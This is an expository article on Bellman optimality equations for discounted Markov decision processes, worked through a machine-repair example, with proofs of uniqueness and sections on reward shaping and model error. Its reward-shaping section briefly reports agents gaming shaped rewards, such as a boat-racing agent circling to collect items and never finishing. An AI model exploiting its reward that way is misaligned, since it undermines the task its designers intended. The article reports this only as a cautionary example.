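# Bellman optimality equations for discounted Markov decision processes, with one agent and with several

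## What a Markov decision process is

The Bellman optimality equation describes the best result an agent can achieve when it makes repeated decisions with lasting effects. The best achievable value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, for the action that makes this sum largest. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed the idea in the 1950s as part of dynamic programming, a way of solving a long decision problem one step at a time. Economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers use it, and so do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

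The Bellman optimality equation applies to a Markov decision process (MDP), which models one agent acting in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The move is often partly random.

The two-agent version of an MDP was published before the single-agent theory was complete. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described two opponents whose joint choice at each step determines both a payment between them and the probabilities of the next state, and proved that such a game has a value. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. With only one agent, the game becomes an MDP, so Shapley's paper already covered much of the single-agent problem without presenting it as such. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, surveyed what he called multi-stage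 decision processes, and his book *Dynamic Programming* followed in 1957. In April of that year, Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied an equipment replacement problem without discounting. He showed that, under certain conditions, the best total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ronald Howard's 1960 book introduced policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a plan and improving it. The statistician David Blackwell credited that book with solving the discounted problem for one agent, and judged the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult".

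### States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards

Bellman's 1957 paper ends with the example of a machine that ages, breaks down and needs repair. A much simpler machine with two states, Good and Worn, is enough to show every part of the model. The owner can run the machine in either state but can repair it only in Worn.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 6 | Good or Worn, with probability 0.5 each |
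| Worn | Run | 2 | Worn, for certain |
| Worn | Repair | −3 | Good, for certain |

In general, S is the set of states and A is the set of actions, both finite here. The definition in Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* lets the available actions differ from state to state, as they do for this machine.

The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the current state is s and the agent takes action a. For the machine, P(Worn|Good, run) = 0.5 and P(Good|Worn, repair) = 1. For each state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

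The reward r(s,a) is the expected amount the agent receives immediately for taking action a in state s. Costs are negative rewards. Some papers, such as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), also let the reward depend on the next state. This makes no difference when only expected sums matter. For example, if running a Good machine brought in 8 when it stayed Good and 4 when it wore out, r(Good, run) would still be 6.

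The two Worn rows show the owner's dilemma. Repairing the machine instead of running it gives up 5 immediately, since it costs 3 and forgoes 2. In return, the machine goes back to the state where it earns 6. Whether repairing is worthwhile depends on how much later rewards count.

### The discount factor

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ at the next step, r₂ after that and so on, the discounted sum is

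r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The agent aims to maximize the expected value of this sum. For the machine's owner, γ = 0.9, so a reward of 6 counts as 6 today, 5.4 one step from now and about 2.09 ten steps from now.

The discount factor γ can be read as impatience, a preference for money now over money later. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, point out that one can also treat 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after each step. The owner then values income equally whenever it arrives, but the business has a one-in-ten chance of closing after every step. Shapley's games also had some chance of ending at every step whatever the players did, which kept the expected payoffs finite, according to the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

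The mathematical reason for requiring γ < 1 is to keep total reward finite. Without discounting, a worn machine that earns 2 per period forever and a machine that earns 6 both earn infinite totals, so the totals cannot rank them. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no discounted sum exceeds M/(1 − γ). For the machine, M = 6 and γ = 0.9, so no plan can be worth more than 60. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, derives the same bound for Shapley's setting, with the smallest stopping probability in place of 1 − γ.

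### The Markov property

The machine's table has a strong assumption built into it. Once the owner knows that the machine is Good, nothing about its past improves the forecast: it may have been Good for twenty steps or have come back from repair a moment ago, and the chance of wear is 0.5 either way. This is the Markov property. In symbols, with sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t,

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

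Under the Markov property, the past can influence the future only through the current state. Whether the property holds therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the state. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* give an example from classical mechanics, where positions and momenta are enough to predict the motion of a rigid body (given its inertia and the torques on it) without any knowledge of its earlier path. Positions alone are not enough, because a ball in mid-air may be rising or falling.

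Suppose that a freshly repaired machine always survives its first run and wears out with probability 0.5 on each later run. The state Good no longer determines the probabilities of the next state, because they also depend on whether the machine has run since its repair. Splitting Good into two states, Fresh and Used, gives a three-state model that has the Markov property again. Running a Fresh machine always makes it Used, and running a Used machine leaves it Used or Worn with equal probability.

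Bellman did the same for a machine with k possible sources of failure, where the chance of trouble at each depended on how many items the machine had produced since someone last examined that part. He therefore took the list of counts (n₁, n₂, …, nₖ) as the state.

The lecture notes *MDP Basics* show that any step-by-step decision problem becomes an MDP if the state is everything that has happened so far. They also point out that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Worse, no history occurs twice within a run, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how little of the history the state needs to include.

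An agent that cannot see the true state can sometimes summarize its past observations in a few numbers. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an object that is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor that identifies the correct room with probability 0.85. After one reading of "left", the probability that the object is in the left room is 0.85. After a second reading of "left", it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. This probability summarizes all the readings so far, so the agent can keep it and discard them. Such a distribution over the hidden states is called a belief. Beliefs obey the Markov property, so a problem with hidden states can be converted into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The conversion is exact, but the new problem has a continuum of states instead of two, so a table with one row per state is no longer possible.

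### Policies and the value of following one

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history and may randomise. Most of the theory needs only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and do not change with time. A stationary policy gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and it is deterministic if it gives probability 1 to a single action in each state. The agent can do as well with a stationary policy as with a more complicated one, for reasons explained with the optimality equation.

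The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s],

where E stands for the expected value when the agent follows π throughout. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the corresponding sum when the agent takes action a first, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on.

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find these numbers. Take the first reward out of the sum. What remains is γ times another discounted sum of the same kind, starting one step later from the next state s'. By the Markov property, the way the agent reached s' makes no difference to what it can expect from there, so the expected value of the remaining sum is V^π(s'). Averaging over the possible next states gives

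Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'),

and averaging this over the policy's own choice of action gives

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a).

Put together, these make one equation per state. Let V be the column of values, r the column of expected rewards under the policy, and P the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Then

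V = r + γPV.

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, and it always has exactly one solution. It can be rearranged as (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. Neyman proves that I − γP is invertible by giving its inverse, I + γP + γ²P² + …. Multiplying the first n + 1 terms of this series by I − γP gives I − γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state t steps later, so they never exceed 1. Since γ is less than 1, the term γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹ goes to zero as n grows.

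The argument requires only that the state move by fixed probabilities, so it also applies when two players each follow a stationary policy. Attia and Oliu-Barton start from the same linear system in their study of stochastic games.

### Evaluating "never repair"

Suppose the owner runs the machine in both states and never repairs it. The two equations are

V(Worn) = 2 + 0.9 V(Worn),

V(Good) = 6 + 0.9 [0.5 V(Good) + 0.5 V(Worn)].

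The first gives V(Worn) = 2/0.1 = 20. Substituting that into the second gives V(Good) = 15 + 0.45 V(Good), so V(Good) = 15/0.55, or about 27.27.

Calculating the value from the definition takes longer but gives the same answer. A machine that starts Good is still Good after t runs with probability 0.5ᵗ, so its expected reward at step t is 2 + 4 × 0.5ᵗ, which falls from 6 to 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. The constant 2 has a discounted sum of 20, and the 4 × 0.5ᵗ term adds 4/(1 − 0.45), or about 7.27. Starting in Good therefore raises the value by only about 7 under this policy, because the machine soon wears out and stays worn.

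The row for Good in the inverse matrix has the entries 1.82 and 8.18, which are the expected discounted numbers of steps that the machine spends in Good and in Worn. They add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by the rewards 6 and 2 and adding the products gives the value 27.27 again.

Many game theorists, including Neyman, multiply every discounted sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average reward per step. On that scale, rather than the one used here, "never repair" is worth 2 from Worn and about 2.73 from Good. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

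Action values let the owner check whether departing from the policy once would help, without evaluating a new policy. In Worn, running has the action value 20, which is the policy's own value there. Repairing once and then never again has the action value −3 + 0.9 × 27.27, or about 21.55, so the owner does better by repairing once than by never repairing.

Suppose instead that the owner tosses a fair coin each time the machine is Worn and repairs it on heads. The expected reward in Worn falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, but the machine now returns to Good half the time. The same two-equation calculation gives V(Worn) = 24.25 and V(Good) = 30.75, both higher than under "never repair".

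## The Bellman optimality equation and why it has one solution

An owner who repairs a worn machine half the time does better than one who never repairs it, but there are infinitely many other policies. Only two policies are deterministic and stationary, always repairing a worn machine and never repairing it. Those two are easy to compare, but larger problems have too many deterministic stationary policies to compare one by one. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* point out that the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million. Bellman blamed difficulties of this kind on "a demand for too much information". He argued that an agent needs only a rule that picks the present action from the current state, and doesn't have to settle all its future decisions in advance.

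The Bellman optimality equation turns this idea into one equation per state:

V*(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V*(s')].

Here V*(s) is the least upper bound on the expected discounted sum of rewards from s over all policies, including those that randomise or use the history. This is the smallest number that no policy's expected sum exceeds, and we have not yet shown that some policy reaches it.

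### Splitting off the first step

Take any policy σ. In state s it chooses action a with probability σ(a|s), and the agent collects r(s,a) and moves to some state s'. From there the agent follows the rest of σ, which is itself a policy. Call it τ, and note that it may depend on s and a. The value of σ then splits into the first reward and everything after it:

V^σ(s) = Σₐ σ(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V^τ(s')].

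Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, makes the same split for policies that depend on the history. Since no policy is worth more than V*(s') from s', replacing V^τ(s') by V*(s') can only raise the expression in brackets. The sum over a is then a weighted average of such expressions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore

V^σ(s) ≤ maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V*(s')].

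This holds for every policy σ, so it also holds with V*(s) on the left.

For the opposite inequality, let the agent take the action that maximizes the right-hand side and then, from the next state s', follow a policy whose value is within ε > 0 of V*(s'). Such a policy exists because V*(s') is a least upper bound. Policies may use the history, so the combined plan is also a policy, and its value from s is at least the right-hand side minus γε. V*(s) is at least this large for every ε > 0, so it is at least the right-hand side. The two sides are therefore equal.

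### The principle of optimality

Bellman derived equations of this type from what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and decision were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. Suppose the owner has a best plan for a Good machine. Once the machine wears out, the rest of that plan must also be a best plan for someone who starts with a worn one. Otherwise, the owner could improve the whole plan by replacing the rest with something better.

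This argument applies only to states that the agent might reach. If a Good machine never wore out, an owner starting in Good could plan any action for Worn without losing money. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, therefore distinguishes a policy that is optimal for a given starting state from one that is uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every state. Solving the Bellman equation gives a uniformly optimal policy. From here on, "optimal" means uniformly optimal.

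### The equation for action values

Q*(s,a) is the best expected discounted sum after taking action a in state s. The agent receives r(s,a) and then does as well as possible from the next state, so

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V*(s').

This is exactly the expression in brackets in the optimality equation, which therefore shortens to

V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a).

Using this to replace V*(s') gives an equation in Q* alone:

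Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) maxₐ' Q*(s',a').

Looking one step ahead from V* gives Q*, and taking the largest Q* value in each state gives V*. The V* form has fewer unknowns (two for the machine, against three for the Q* form). But *MDP Basics* points out that an agent with Q* can choose its best action without knowing the transition probabilities. An agent with only V* needs them to look ahead.

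### The Bellman operator

V* solves the optimality equation, but a solution is guaranteed to be V* only if the equation has no others. Bellman expected in 1954 that the physical background of a problem would usually supply the conditions for a unique solution. For a finite MDP with γ < 1, the solution is always unique, and the proof is short.

The Bellman operator T takes any guess V at the values and returns the right-hand side of the equation:

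(TV)(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s')].

One can read TV as the best result for an agent that acts once more and then leaves, receiving V(s') as a final payment. A solution of the optimality equation is a fixed point of T, a function that T leaves unchanged. For the machine at γ = 0.9, T turns a guess of g for Good and w for Worn into

Good: 6 + 0.45g + 0.45w,

Worn: the larger of 2 + 0.9w and −3 + 0.9g.

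A guess of 0 for both states becomes 6 and 2, and a guess of 10 for both becomes 15 and 11.

T is monotone, meaning that if U(s) ≤ V(s) in every state, then (TU)(s) ≤ (TV)(s) in every state. The probabilities are never negative, so replacing U by V cannot lower any of the expressions in brackets, and therefore cannot lower the largest of them.

Adding a constant c to every value raises every result by γc. The probabilities add up to 1, so each expression in brackets rises by γc, and so does the largest. In the machine example, raising both guesses from 0 to 10 raised both results by 9.

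Together, these two properties make T a contraction. Measure the distance between two guesses by their largest difference in any state:

‖U − V‖ = maxₛ |U(s) − V(s)|.

Call this distance d. Then U ≤ V + d in every state. Applying T to both sides preserves the inequality, because T is monotone, and the constant d comes out as γd:

TU ≤ T(V + d) = TV + γd.

Exchanging U and V gives TV ≤ TU + γd. In every state, then, TU and TV differ by at most γd, which means that

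‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ ‖U − V‖.

The proof used only the monotonicity of T and the effect of adding a constant to its input. *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1965) states the general result that a monotone operator on bounded functions is a contraction if, for some fixed β < 1, adding any constant c ≥ 0 to its input raises its output by at most βc. These sufficient conditions are popular with economists because they are usually easier to check than the contraction inequality itself.

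Whether T brings two guesses closer together can depend on how the distance between them is measured. Suppose there are two states, both of which always lead to the first, and two guesses differ by 1 in the first state and agree in the second. After one application of T with γ = 0.9, the guesses differ by 0.9 in both states. The largest difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, but the sum of the differences has grown from 1 to 1.8.

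The values of "never repair", 27.27 in Good and 20 in Worn, illustrate the contraction. They fall short of V* by 4.80 and 5.86 (the next part computes V*). Applying T once leaves Good at 27.27 and raises Worn to 21.55, so the gaps become 4.80 and 4.32. The largest gap falls from 5.86 to 4.80, which is more than the guaranteed 10 percent, even though the gap in Good does not change.

### Exactly one fixed point

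By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point. A space is complete, roughly, if it has no gaps where a limit should be. Lists of real numbers with one entry per state form such a space.

To see why a fixed point exists, start from any guess and apply T again and again. If the first application changes the values by at most d, the second changes them by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d and so on. All the changes after the n-th application add up to at most γⁿd/(1 − γ), which goes to zero, so the values settle on a limit. T leaves that limit unchanged, because T sends nearby guesses to nearby results. (Repeating T is also a practical way of computing the solution.)

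The Bellman optimality equation has at most one solution. If U and V are both fixed points of T, then ‖U − V‖ = ‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖. Since γ < 1, the distance ‖U − V‖ must be zero, so U = V.

V* satisfies the equation, so it is the unique fixed point. Any function that satisfies the equation in every state is therefore V*, even if it was found by guessing.

### The optimal plan for the machine

At γ = 0.9 the machine's equations are

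V*(Good) = 6 + 0.45 V*(Good) + 0.45 V*(Worn),

V*(Worn) = max{2 + 0.9 V*(Worn), −3 + 0.9 V*(Good)}.

Only the second equation involves a choice. Suppose repairing is better, so V*(Worn) = −3 + 0.9 V*(Good). Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.145 V*(Good) = 4.65, so V*(Good) = 32.07 and V*(Worn) = 25.86.

Running a worn machine once and then acting optimally is worth 2 + 0.9 × 25.86, or 25.28, which is less than the 25.86 from repairing it. Repairing therefore attains the maximum, as supposed, and both equations hold. Their solution is unique, so these numbers are the optimal values.

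| State | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of what follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 6 | 26.07 | 32.07 |
| Worn | Run | 2 | 23.28 | 25.28 |
| Worn | Repair | −3 | 28.86 | 25.86 |

Repairing yields 5 less reward now and about 5.59 more later, so its value is only about 0.59 higher. A modest change in γ could reverse the decision.

If we instead suppose that running is better in Worn, we get the values of "never repair", 27.27 and 20. These fail the check because repairing once in Worn would be worth 21.55, which is more than 20. The same test works for any MDP. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal exactly when its value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

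### Why the greedy policy is optimal

A policy is greedy for V* if in each state it picks an action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation. Let π be such a policy, and let T^π be the operator that uses π's action in each state instead of maximising. Because π picks maximising actions, T^π V* = TV* = V*. So V* solves V = T^π V, which is the linear system for the value of π. The only solution of that system is V^π, so V^π = V*.

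This proves that some policy reaches the upper bound V* from every state at once. The policy is deterministic and stationary, and V* is an upper bound for all policies, so neither randomising nor remembering the past can improve on it. V* is unique, but there may be several optimal policies. If two actions tie for best in some state, the agent may take either or mix them.

We can also calculate exactly how much any other policy loses. The shortfall of action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is never negative and is zero for greedy actions. For the machine, running in Worn has a shortfall of 0.59, and the other two entries have none.

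Grand-Clément considers an agent that follows an arbitrary policy for some number of steps and then leaves with V* of its current state as a final payment. Each step yields an expected reward plus discounted next value of Q*(s,a), which is V*(s) minus the shortfall. Adding up n steps, the intermediate values cancel, and the agent's total is V*(s₀) minus the expected discounted shortfalls along the way. The final payment has a weight of γⁿ, so it fades to nothing as n grows. This leaves

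V^σ(s) = V*(s) − (expected discounted sum of shortfalls under σ).

Grand-Clément needs only the inequality V^σ ≤ V*, but the exact version explains the earlier numbers. An owner who starts in Worn and never repairs spends a discounted total of 10 steps there and loses 0.586 at each. The total loss is 5.86, the difference between 25.86 and 20. Starting in Good, the same owner spends 8.18 discounted steps in Worn and loses 4.80. The owner who tosses a coin, starting in Worn, spends 5.5 discounted steps there and runs the machine half the time, so the loss is 1.61, which reduces 25.86 to the 24.25 found earlier.

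*The Fundamental Theorem* reaches the same conclusion about memory by counting visits. Rewards depend only on the current state and action, so a policy's value depends only on the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For any given start, a stationary policy produces the same numbers if it takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to that state.

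One owner runs the machine at the first step, whatever its state, and after that repairs it whenever it is Worn. Starting in Worn, this owner spends 128/29 (about 4.41) discounted steps there and runs the machine in one of them. A second owner, who ignores the past and runs a worn machine with probability 29/128 on every visit, has the same visit counts from that start, and both plans are worth 25.28. The plans differ in value when the machine starts in Good, where the first owner gets the full 32.07 and the second gets only 31.59. So the counting argument shows that memory is unnecessary for a given start, but the greedy policy is needed to do best from all states at once.

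### Two facts behind the proof

For a given V, the agent can maximise (TV)(s) separately in each state, because it depends on the action in s and on no other choice. With 20 states and two actions in each, this takes 20 comparisons instead of a search through about a million deterministic policies. This separation is far from obvious, because a policy's value can contain products of the probabilities it uses in different states, as Grand-Clément shows in a five-state example. In general the value is not a concave function of the policy, so the standard guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply.

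A pure action always achieves the maximum over mixtures, because randomising between actions earns a weighted average of their Q* values, and an average never exceeds its largest entry. If the owner runs a worn machine once with probability p and then acts optimally, the value is 25.86 − 0.59p, which is highest at p = 0. Deterministic policies are also easier to defend in practice. Grand-Clément mentions medicine, where a doctor might struggle to explain a treatment chosen at random.

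Both facts fail when there are several agents, and Garrido-Merchán traces nearly every difficulty of the multi-agent case to one of these failures. An agent's best action in a state depends on what the others do, so their policies link the separate problems. An agent may also have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it.

### Without discounting, or with unbounded rewards

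At γ = 1, adding a constant c to every value raises every result by the whole of c, so T no longer has to bring guesses closer together. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a small counterexample with two states, x and y. Staying put earns 0, and switching to the other state costs 1. The best plan is never to switch, so the true value is 0 in both states. The Bellman equations are

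V(x) = max{V(x), V(y) − 1},

V(y) = max{V(y), V(x) − 1},

and any two values that differ by at most 1 satisfy them. One solution is V(x) = 0 and V(y) = 1. According to these values, staying and switching are equally good in x, so a greedy agent might switch and lose 1 for nothing. With γ = 0.9 the only solution is 0 in both states.

By contrast, the machine's equations have no finite solution at γ = 1, because the equation for Worn would require V(Worn) to be at least 2 + V(Worn).

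An agent that does not discount can do badly even if it acts greedily on the correct values. Suppose that at each step it can either collect 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. The best achievable total is 1. Waiting once and then collecting also yields 1, so waiting is a greedy action. But an agent that waits at every step never collects anything, even though none of its actions has a shortfall. This happens because the final payment in Grand-Clément's argument keeps its full weight however long the agent waits.

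Some undiscounted problems do have a unique solution under an added condition. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) deals with tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as eventually reaching a goal. The Bellman equation for these tasks has several solutions at γ = 1, but only the true one remains after setting the value to zero wherever the process is trapped among states that earn no reward.

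Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, replace the contraction with the weaker requirement that repeated evaluation of each policy converge to the same answer from any starting guess. The policy of waiting forever violates this requirement because its evaluation equation is V = V. Under mild technical assumptions, the requirement ensures that the Bellman equation has a unique solution and that an optimal policy exists. This result covers a classic problem in statistics, in which someone pays for each new observation until ready to choose between two hypotheses about where the data come from. The equation for that problem has one solution even without discounting, provided the two hypotheses predict different distributions of data.

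The full set of solutions to the Bellman equation can be harder to characterize for shortest-path problems with infinitely many states. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) left this question open even for linear systems with quadratic costs.

Discounting is not enough by itself if the rewards have no bound. A finite table of rewards always has a largest entry, so this can happen only with infinitely many states or actions. Let the states be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a single action that leads from n to n + 1 and earns (10/9)ⁿ. At γ = 0.9 the growth exactly cancels the discounting. Every step adds 1 to the discounted sum from state 0, and the true value is infinite. Yet the Bellman equation

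V(n) = (10/9)ⁿ + 0.9 V(n + 1)

has the finite solution V(n) = (10/9)ⁿ(c − n) for every number c. There are infinitely many solutions, and all of them are wrong.

Unbounded rewards cause no problem if they grow slowly enough. *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Harrison, 1972) shows that an optimal stationary policy exists when there are finitely many actions and the expected next reward minus the current one stays bounded. The example above violates this condition because each reward is a ninth larger than the last, so the increases themselves grow without limit.

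With bounded rewards, the contraction proof also works for infinitely many states. But when there is a continuum of states, taking a maximum over a continuum of actions can turn a Borel measurable function into one that is not, and Borel measurability is the usual requirement for computing the function's expected value at the next step. Light's theorem therefore assumes that T keeps functions within a suitable class and that some measurable policy attains the maximum. Both assumptions hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions.

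## What transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor each do

For the machine, one inequality shows how the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor together affect the decision to repair. Let p be the probability that a Good machine wears out during a run (0.5 so far), and suppose that the owner never repairs. A Good machine earns 4 more per step than a Worn one for as long as it stays Good, and it is still Good after t runs with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. A Good machine is therefore worth 4/(1 − γ(1 − p)) more than a Worn one. One repair gives up 5 now and gains this difference a step later, so it pays for itself when

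4γ / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ≥ 5.

If the left side is less than 5, "never repair" satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal. If it is more than 5, "never repair" does not satisfy the equation, so the only other deterministic stationary policy, always repairing, must be optimal. If the two sides are equal, both policies are optimal. Always repairing is therefore optimal when γ ≥ 5/(9 − 5p). With p = 0.5, the threshold is 10/13, or about 0.77.

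At γ = 0.9 the left side is 6.55, so the owner would still repair if the price of a repair rose from 3 to 4.5, or if p rose to 0.68.

### Rescaling rewards and adding a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as when converting dollars to cents, multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses this scaling to turn fractional rewards into whole numbers.

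Adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy in every state. If the machine's owner receives an extra 3 per step, no reward is negative any more, and at γ = 0.9 the optimal values rise by 30, to 62.07 and 55.86. Repairing is still better than running, by the same 0.59.

The constant is harmless only if every policy receives it for the same length of time. Consider again the agent that can either collect 1 and stop or wait with no reward, now with γ = 0.9. It should collect at once. If every step gives an extra 0.2, stopping at once yields 1.2, while waiting forever yields 0.2/0.1 = 2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this effect in tasks that end, where a bonus at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish. Continuing to add the constant after the task ends removes the problem.

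### Potential-based shaping

In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, and designers add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, often goes wrong. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that should ride a bicycle to a goal and gets an extra reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race.

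Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

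Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's state value and action values in s therefore fall by Φ(s), so the new Q*(s,a) is the old one minus Φ(s). Because this reduction is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change.

Suppose that γ = 0.7, so the owner should never repair, and that a designer wants to encourage good maintenance. A plain bonus of 7 for each repair outweighs the 5 that a repair gives up, so the owner will always repair. A potential of 10 for Good and 0 for Worn also adds 7 to the reward for each repair. But it lowers the value of being in Good by 10, or 7 when discounted by one step, which cancels the added reward, so the owner should still never repair.

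*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive bonuses. Looping gives the agent no advantage, because the discounted total of all bonuses is the same for every policy.

If the potential Φ is V*, the shaped reward is r(s,a) + γV*(s') − V*(s). Its expected value is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the machine example with γ = 0.9, running in Worn has an expected shaped reward of −0.59. An agent can therefore act optimally by maximizing only the expected immediate shaped reward. However, a designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem, so in practice Φ is a guess, such as minus the distance to the goal.

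Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus on transitions that is not of this form (apart from rescaling and shifting the original rewards), there are transition probabilities and rewards for which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. Such a bonus may do no harm in a particular MDP, but the designer can't be sure of this without knowing the MDP. For example, an extra 1 for each repair doesn't change the optimal policy at γ = 0.9, where repairing is already optimal.

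If a run ends after T steps, the sum of the bonuses is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run ended. The potential of every final state must therefore be zero. Adding a constant c to the potential of all the other states still preserves the optimum, but it is no longer harmless to learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that this changes the bonus by −c(1 − γ) at ordinary steps and by −c at the last one, so the learner receives a large jump in the bonus when the run ends.

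Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, deliberately break the rule about final states. They train language models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as whether an alarm has the right time. The reward is 1 for complete success, plus half the change in the fraction of checks passed at each turn. A success scores 1.5 and a failure less than 0.5, so a policy that always succeeds is still best. If success is uncertain, the added reward can change which policy is best. For example, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise passes no checks scores 0.75 on average, while one that succeeds 45 percent of the time and otherwise passes 90 percent of the checks scores 0.92.

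Even a correct potential changes how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that starts with Q-values higher by Φ. A good potential therefore works like good initial Q-values, and a bad one can slow learning.

### How errors in the transition probabilities spread

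An owner who doesn't know that p = 0.5 has to estimate it, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. Let P be the true transition matrix under some fixed policy, P̂ the estimated one, and V and V̂ the values that they give. Suppose that in each row the absolute differences between true and estimated probabilities add up to at most ε. Subtracting V̂ = r + γP̂V̂ from V = r + γPV gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

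The term γ(P − P̂)V is the error from predicting one step with P̂ instead of P. If the entries in a row of P̂ are off by ε in total, the row puts a probability of at most ε/2 on the wrong next states, because each row sums to 1. This changes the expected next value by at most ε/2 times the gap between the highest and lowest values in V. If the rewards span a range of width R, that gap is at most R/(1 − γ).

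The term γP̂(V − V̂) is the discounted average of the errors at the next state, so it is at most γ‖V − V̂‖. Therefore

‖V − V̂‖ ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)) + γ‖V − V̂‖,

‖V − V̂‖ ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²).

This result is the simulation lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong next state can affect all later rewards. The other is the discounted number of steps at which the predicted next state can be wrong. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the first factor times the largest reward as V_max. An error of up to δ in each reward adds at most δ/(1 − γ), with only one factor, because it doesn't change the predicted next state.

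Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 thus multiplies the possible damage from wrong rewards by 10 and from wrong transition probabilities by about 110. This is one reason problems with a large γ need more data, and they also take longer to solve.

Suppose that the owner always repairs and estimates p at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Then ε = 0.2, R = 9 and the bound at γ = 0.9 is 81. The actual error in the value of Good is only 4.11, since the estimated value is 36.18 and the true value is 32.07. The error is far below the bound because Good and Worn differ in value by only 6.21, while the bound allows for a difference of 90, and because the owner's forecast is wrong only in Good.

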